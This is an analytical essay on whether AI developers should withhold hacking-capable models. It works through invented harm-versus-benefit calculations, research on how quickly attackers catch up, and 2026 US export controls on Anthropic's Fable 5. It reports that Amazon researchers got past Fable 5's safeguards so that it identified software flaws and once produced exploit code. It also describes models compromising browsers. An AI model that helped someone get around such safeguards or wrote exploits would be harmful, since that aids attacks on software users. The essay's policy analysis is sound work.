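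A head start can have limited value even when defenders use it well. Mozilla had early access and fixed the flaws it found in Firefox, yet GLM-5.3 compromised every version of the browser that Epoch AI tested that autumn. An attacker needs only a few usable flaws, so repairing many of them may not reduce the danger by much. Suppose, with invented figures, that a browser has 200 serious flaws and an attacker's search has a 2% chance of finding each one. The attacker has a 98% chance of finding at least one. Fixing 100 flaws lowers that only to 87%, and fixing 180 lowers it to 33%. Most of the benefit comes from the last repairs, which defenders are least likely to reach during a short head start.

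Still, the repairs may have made attacks harder in ways that Epoch AI's test couldn't show. Without those repairs, GLM-5.3 might have succeeded sooner or more cheaply. In the test, each attack on the most recent Firefox versions had to combine a flaw from the patch gap with an unpublished one. Mozilla repaired the unpublished flaw on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it, which should make similar attacks harder.

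Lambert's prediction has also held up in part. The NCSC's "marked rise" in attacks fits an acceleration better than a sudden change, and public infrastructure did not collapse. But a month or two is a short time to judge by, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool and investigators need time to discover what they did with it. A larger problem is that GLM-5.3, the stand-in here for an open-weight Mythos in April, arrived after defenders had spent almost five months preparing. If little went wrong in September, that may be because the preparation worked.

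### The missing April release

Measuring what withholding achieved would require knowing what would have happened if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's parameters in April, which nobody can observe. The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3 came out therefore don't show that withholding was unnecessary, and the thousands of flaws that defenders found don't show that it prevented a disaster.

It isn't clear how a general release of Claude Mythos Preview in April would have changed the balance between attackers and defenders. Criminals could have used it to find flaws in Firefox before Mozilla made its 271 fixes. But every defender would also have had access, instead of about 50 organisations at first and 200 later.

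The repair figures suggest that wider access would have helped attackers more than defenders, at least with open-source software. Maintainers were already asking for fewer reports, so thousands more people searching for flaws would mostly have added to the backlog, while attackers could have used the flaws they found without waiting for maintainers. Wider access would have been more useful to companies that can repair their own code, as the 2,100 fixes made with a public model suggest. Nobody has measured which effect would have been larger.

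Instead of withholding Mythos Preview or publishing its parameters, Anthropic could have sold access to everyone with safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 later that month. Withholding would have prevented less harm relative to that option than relative to publishing the parameters, because safeguards would have stopped some of the misuse. GPT-5.5's public release apparently caused no disaster, but GPT-5.5 was worse at writing exploits than Mythos Preview, so its release doesn't show what would have happened with Mythos Preview. Anthropic said in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos Preview.

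Researchers could still partly measure what withholding the model achieved by giving GLM-5.3 the versions of important programs that people were using in April and in late August, with the same budget for each, and counting how many it could compromise. If it did much better against the April versions, the repairs made in between had reduced what attackers could do with such a model. The test would not show how many of those repairs defenders would have made anyway with public models, or how many criminals would have tried to attack.

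## Deciding whether withholding the newest model is worth it

A developer has to decide whether to withhold a model before anyone knows what criminals would do with it. It can still make a rough estimate of the harm that withholding would avoid:

harm avoided = attempts per month × rise in success × harm per success × months of lag

The rise in success is the new model's marginal uplift, and the lag is how long attackers would have to wait to get the same ability elsewhere. All the figures in these two cases are invented:

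| | Fraud | Network intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per month | 10,000 | 20 |
| Success with the best available model | 2.0% | 5% |
| Success with the new model | 2.1% | 30% |
| Harm per success | $5,000 | $10 million |
| Lag | 6 months | 6 months |
| Harm avoided by withholding | $300,000 | $300 million |

With the new model, the fraudsters succeed 10 more times a month and the intruders only 5 more, but each intrusion does 2,000 times as much damage as each fraud. Withholding the model would not prevent the $6 million of harm that fraudsters would do with older models over the six months. A developer that counted all the fraud, including this $6 million, as harm from its new model would overstate the fraud damage that withholding prevents by a factor of 21.

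The estimate can easily be too high or too low. If the new model also attracted more intruders, and attempts rose from 20 to 40 a month, there would be 12 successes a month instead of 1, and withholding the model would avoid $660 million. If attempts stayed at 20 a month but criminals were slow to adopt the model and used it in only a third of them, withholding it would avoid $100 million. The lag matters less, since AISI's estimate of four to seven months for hacking gives between $200 million and $350 million.

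### What honest users lose

Withholding the new model deprives customers of the value it would have added over older models. Suppose that value is $20 million a month, or $120 million over six months. Withholding would then cost 400 times what it saved in the fraud case, but would save $180 million more than it cost in the intrusion case.

If defenders would have used the new model to prevent one intrusion a month, withholding it from them costs another $60 million and leaves a net benefit of $120 million.

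However, flaws that defenders repair during the lag stay repaired afterwards. Suppose selected defenders get the model early, as in Project Glasswing, and their repairs reduce intruders' later success rate from 30% to 27%. That would prevent 0.6 intrusions a month, a benefit of $72 million over the following year. A developer that lets nobody else use the model gets this benefit only if it looks for flaws in other people's software itself.

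### Three ways to withhold

The next table compares three options in the intrusion case with releasing the model to everyone without safeguards. Vetting users is assumed to prevent 95% of the added harm, and safeguards 60%. These percentages are invented, as are the other figures, which are in millions of dollars.

| | No release | Vetted users only | General release with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
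| Harm avoided during the lag | 300 | 285 | 180 |
| Loss to ordinary customers | −120 | −114 | −12 |
| Loss to defenders | −60 | −12 | −12 |
| Lasting gain from repairs | 0 | 72 | 30 |
| **Net benefit** | **120** | **231** | **186** |

Vetted access does best here only because the safeguards let through so much of the added harm. If they stopped 75% of it, general release would do equally well, and if they stopped more, it would be the best option. The quality of the safeguards can therefore matter more than any other figure in the table, and testers can at least partly measure it before release.

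In the fraud case, all three options cost more than they save. Even safeguards would cost honest users millions of dollars to prevent $180,000 of fraud. If a single model can help with both fraud and hacking, its developer can filter hacking requests strictly without restricting help with ordinary letters.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms in June 2026. A small number of trusted partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and everyone else could use Fable 5. When Fable 5's filters block a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. This comes close to withholding only the marginal uplift, since the user still gets the help that was already available. The drawback is that programmers whose harmless requests look suspicious also get the older model, because Anthropic deliberately set the filters to block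 many requests that were probably benign.

### Rare, very large harms

A small chance of disaster can be hard to see in an average. If releasing a model carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that did $100 billion of damage, that risk would add $100 million to the expected harm. At 1 in 100 it would add $1 billion, and at 1 in 10,000 it would add $10 million. A developer that expected six months of withholding to cost honest users $120 million would break even if the chance of the attack were about 1 in 800.

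Trials can't distinguish a chance of 1 in 800 from one of 1 in 8,000, so developers have to use judgement when deciding whether to withhold a model. They could reasonably withhold one that might help with biological weapons even if trials had found no clear uplift.

A patient attacker can wait six months for a comparable open-weight model, so withholding the newest model mostly postpones a disaster unless defenders use the time to make the attack harder or less deadly.

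A short delay can also be worth it for what the developer learns. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model would enable $10 billion of harm, and another month of testing would show whether it would. Waiting would cost honest users and defenders $30 million at the rates used above, while releasing the model immediately would have an expected cost of $500 million. The case for waiting is strongest when the developer plans to publish the model's parameters, because that can't be undone.

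### An estimate for Mythos Preview

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published a calculation of this kind in July. They wanted AI companies to adopt common limits on risk, and estimated how much harm a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would add each year under different release conditions:

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
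| Anyone, as open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion |

They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, plausibly between $100 billion and $1 trillion. They divided this among ten kinds of attack and judged how many more attempts AI would cause and how many of those would succeed. For ransomware against large companies, for instance, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 10% more with it. If 60% of the extra 5,000 succeed and each does $4 million of damage, the added harm is $12 billion a year.

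These figures are hard to use in deciding whether to withhold a model because their baseline is a world without AI. By the same method, a model from before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 already adds $49.9 billion a year. Mythos Preview adds $18 billion a year beyond that, about a quarter of the headline figure, or roughly $7 billion over the 143 days between its announcement and the release of GLM-5.3. Compared with GPT-5.5, which Anterola and colleagues put at $55.9 billion, Mythos Preview adds $12 billion more a year.

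Even the $18 billion estimate depends heavily on ten test runs. It uses Mythos Preview's 60% success rate on The Last Ones, but ten runs are consistent with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. That would put the estimate between $8 billion and $26 billion. Those figures don't include the larger uncertainty about whether success on an undefended cyber range carries over to real companies.

Another assumption is that defenders get no benefit from AI, which makes the estimate too high. It is also too low in one way, because it counts only extra attempts and leaves out any improvement in attacks that criminals would have made anyway. If AI raised the success rate of the original 50,000 ransomware attempts from 50% to 60%, that alone would add $20 billion, more than the $12 billion in the estimate.

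The comparison between release conditions is the least supported. Anterola and colleagues assumed that publishing the parameters doubles the harm and that vetting users removes more than 99% of it. They say these multipliers are their own unsourced guesses, to be replaced with audit data on how often vetting and filters fail, so the table isn't evidence that vetted access works. If vetting let through ten times as much misuse as they assumed, the harm would be $3.2 billion a year.

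They did not estimate a similar total for biological weapons, because they found the evidence too thin. Their most practical proposal, which doesn't depend on the dollar figures, is to require stronger safeguards on any model that can finish The Last Ones, whichever company built it. Compliance is easy to check, but the rule doesn't account for what attackers already have. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, finished the range once in ten attempts, so the rule would restrict new closed models even though anyone could download one that meets the same threshold.

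### How quickly attackers catch up

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) treats the choice as a race between attackers and defenders. In its model, attackers catch up with a withheld capability at a rate λ, and society discounts future harm at a rate ρ. Withholding then removes this share of the harm that attackers would ever do with the capability:

share removed = ρ / (λ + ρ)

At a discount rate of 10% a year, withholding the model removes 4% of the harm if attackers take five months on average to catch up (λ = 2.4 per year), and a third if they take five years. The 4% equals about five months of harm, which can still be a great deal of money.

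Defenders also have to wait for a withheld model. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, controlled access is better if attackers catch up more slowly than a threshold speed, and broad release is better if they catch up faster. But control can be better at any speed if misuse is severe or a release can't be undone, and broad release can be better at any speed if the benefits to honest users are large enough.

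The threshold comes from a version of the model in which each addition to attackers' capability adds the same amount of harm. That assumption poorly fits fraud, where further improvements in writing add almost nothing, and long intrusions, where a small improvement can turn certain failure into frequent success. The result helps show why speed matters, but a developer would still have to judge each harmful task separately.

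*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) presents a RAND model in which people acquire a dangerous capability when they value it more than it costs them. As the cost falls, more people find it worth acquiring, until policing them all may cost more than a government can sustain. Controls can therefore weaken even if policy doesn't change. Like Toner, Sytsma concludes that measures such as export controls only buy time, which governments should use to build defences.

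If costs halve every six or seven months, as in the examples from Pilz and colleagues, a control that doubled the cost would add a delay of only six or seven months. A two-year delay would require raising the cost at least tenfold.

The assumption that costs fall steadily is questionable, though. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the cost of getting a model with its skill at writing exploits immediately fell from the price of training one to the price of renting servers. A single company can therefore end the period at a time that cost trends would not predict. Criminal businesses are also more likely to weigh value against cost than terrorists, who may pay almost anything.

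### When a rival's model is just as dangerous

If withholding a model prevents little harm once attackers have an alternative, a developer can argue for relaxing its safeguards whenever a rival releases an equally dangerous model. Williams and colleagues found that several companies' safety frameworks allow for this. The case for such clauses is that strict safeguards would inconvenience honest users while criminals switched to the rival's model, and might also drive customers to the less careful company.

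Frameworks also account for existing tools by defining danger relative to a baseline. Amazon's threshold for hacking requires material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools", according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so its baseline rises with every public release. OpenAI's threshold for helping novices with biological weapons instead compares the model with tools available in 2021, as Anterola and colleagues report. Only the fixed baseline avoids the problem Alaga and Chen described, where there are many small increases that each look harmless.

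The main objection to rival clauses is that companies can use each release to justify weaker safeguards in the next. Suppose two companies' safeguards each stop 90% of harmful requests. One weakens its safeguards to 80%, the other matches it and later drops to 70%, and then the first follows. Each company can truthfully say that it only matched its rival or went slightly further, yet the share of harmful requests that get through has tripled from 10% to 30%.

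*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that people behave this way. Players in a simulated technology race chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. An experimental game leaves out lawsuits, regulators and reputation, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how real companies would behave. The pattern is still a good reason to distrust a clause that each company applies to itself.

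A company has a much better reason to relax its safeguards when people have already downloaded a model that can do the same task than when only a rival's closed model can. The rival can still tighten the safeguards on a closed model, and is more likely to do so if its competitors haven't weakened theirs. Companies could also agree on minimum safeguards, so that none of them gained customers by offering weaker ones.

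A comparison with existing models can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends new tests whenever a developer changes a model's training, tools or form of release. A model that was no more helpful for harmful tasks than its rivals when used as a chatbot might be much more helpful once it could run programs.

### US release controls in 2026

The US government began to influence these decisions with an executive order on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and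 to work with the government to choose those partners. The order said it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been out for three days. The department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

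The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that an unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns.

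Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. It later reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 had all found them, and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If that is right, this particular bypass did not make attackers more likely to succeed, and closing it off by withdrawing the model prevented no harm.

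Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. A bypass that reveals something harmless may also suggest that other bypasses could reveal something worse, and officials could not have known on the first day what two weeks of testing would show. That uncertainty might justify a short pause, but it doesn't justify a ban based on nationality, which cut off honest foreign users while leaving American criminals legally free to use the model.

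The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day after 19 days offline. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless programming requests. CyberScoop expected the filter to make Fable 5 harder to use for defence.

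Anthropic also proposed a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. Its first criterion is how much more a bypass lets the user do than existing tools, including weaker AI models. Such a scale would have given the government and the company an agreed way to settle their dispute, although someone other than the developer would have to score the bypasses.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this limit. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. By mid-July, Constantin (2026) had reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from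 Anthropic and OpenAI.

Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that this amounts to licensing, because a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's models can't easily refuse a "voluntary" request. In an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted that the administration still hadn't published its framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. He worries that a president could use such a system to reward friends and punish critics. But he accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants Congress to set the rules and courts to review the decisions. Anthropic likewise says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process.

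Secrecy also makes it impossible for outsiders to judge whether these controls reduce misuse. The June order calls for assessing how capable a model is at hacking, but it doesn't require a comparison with models that attackers can already use. If the unpublished framework doesn't require one either, the government could restrict models that add almost nothing to the danger. It could equally be making careful comparisons in private.

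### Where an older model is enough

When attackers can manage with an older model, it is better to target the other things they need. Sytsma recommends this for the long run, because those things may stay scarce after the AI becomes freely available.

For fraud, the scarce input is a way to collect the money. Banks can hold unusual transfers or check that the name on an account matches the intended recipient. In the invented fraud case, checks that stopped a tenth of successful frauds would reduce the success rate from 2.0% to 1.8% and save $600,000 over six months. That is twice what withholding the new model would save, and the saving wouldn't end when an open-weight model caught up. But if a bank handled 10 million honest payments in that time and wrongly held 1% of them, it would delay 100,000 payments. Checks on transfers also can't stop frauds in which a courier collects gold at the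 victim's door.

An influence operation needs an audience, and when a platform removes an established account, the operator loses all its followers, which a better model can't restore. Removing new accounts early also helps. The Chinese campaign against Takaichi lost almost 200 this way in a few days. Platform enforcement works less well against operations that place articles in real newspapers, where editors would have to check who their contributors are.

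Faster patching protects against any attacker who relies on known flaws, whatever model they use. Cutting the median repair time in Verizon's data from 43 days to three weeks would reduce the time attackers have to exploit a typical flaw by about half, far more than denying them a slightly faster model would.

The June order helps somewhat with this. It set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes, and told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. But the grants it mentions are for developing AI that detects flaws, and the bottleneck in Project Glasswing was repairing them.

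In biology, companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and check whether an order matches a known dangerous organism. Screening acts when a plan on a computer becomes physical, and it applies equally to people who used an old model, a new one or none. But people may have other ways to get what they need, so Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance of passing such a step from all the available routes together. If there are two independent routes, each with a 20% chance of success, someone who can try both has a 36% chance, and closing one still leaves 20%. Screening is most useful when every supplier does it and governments also control the alternatives.
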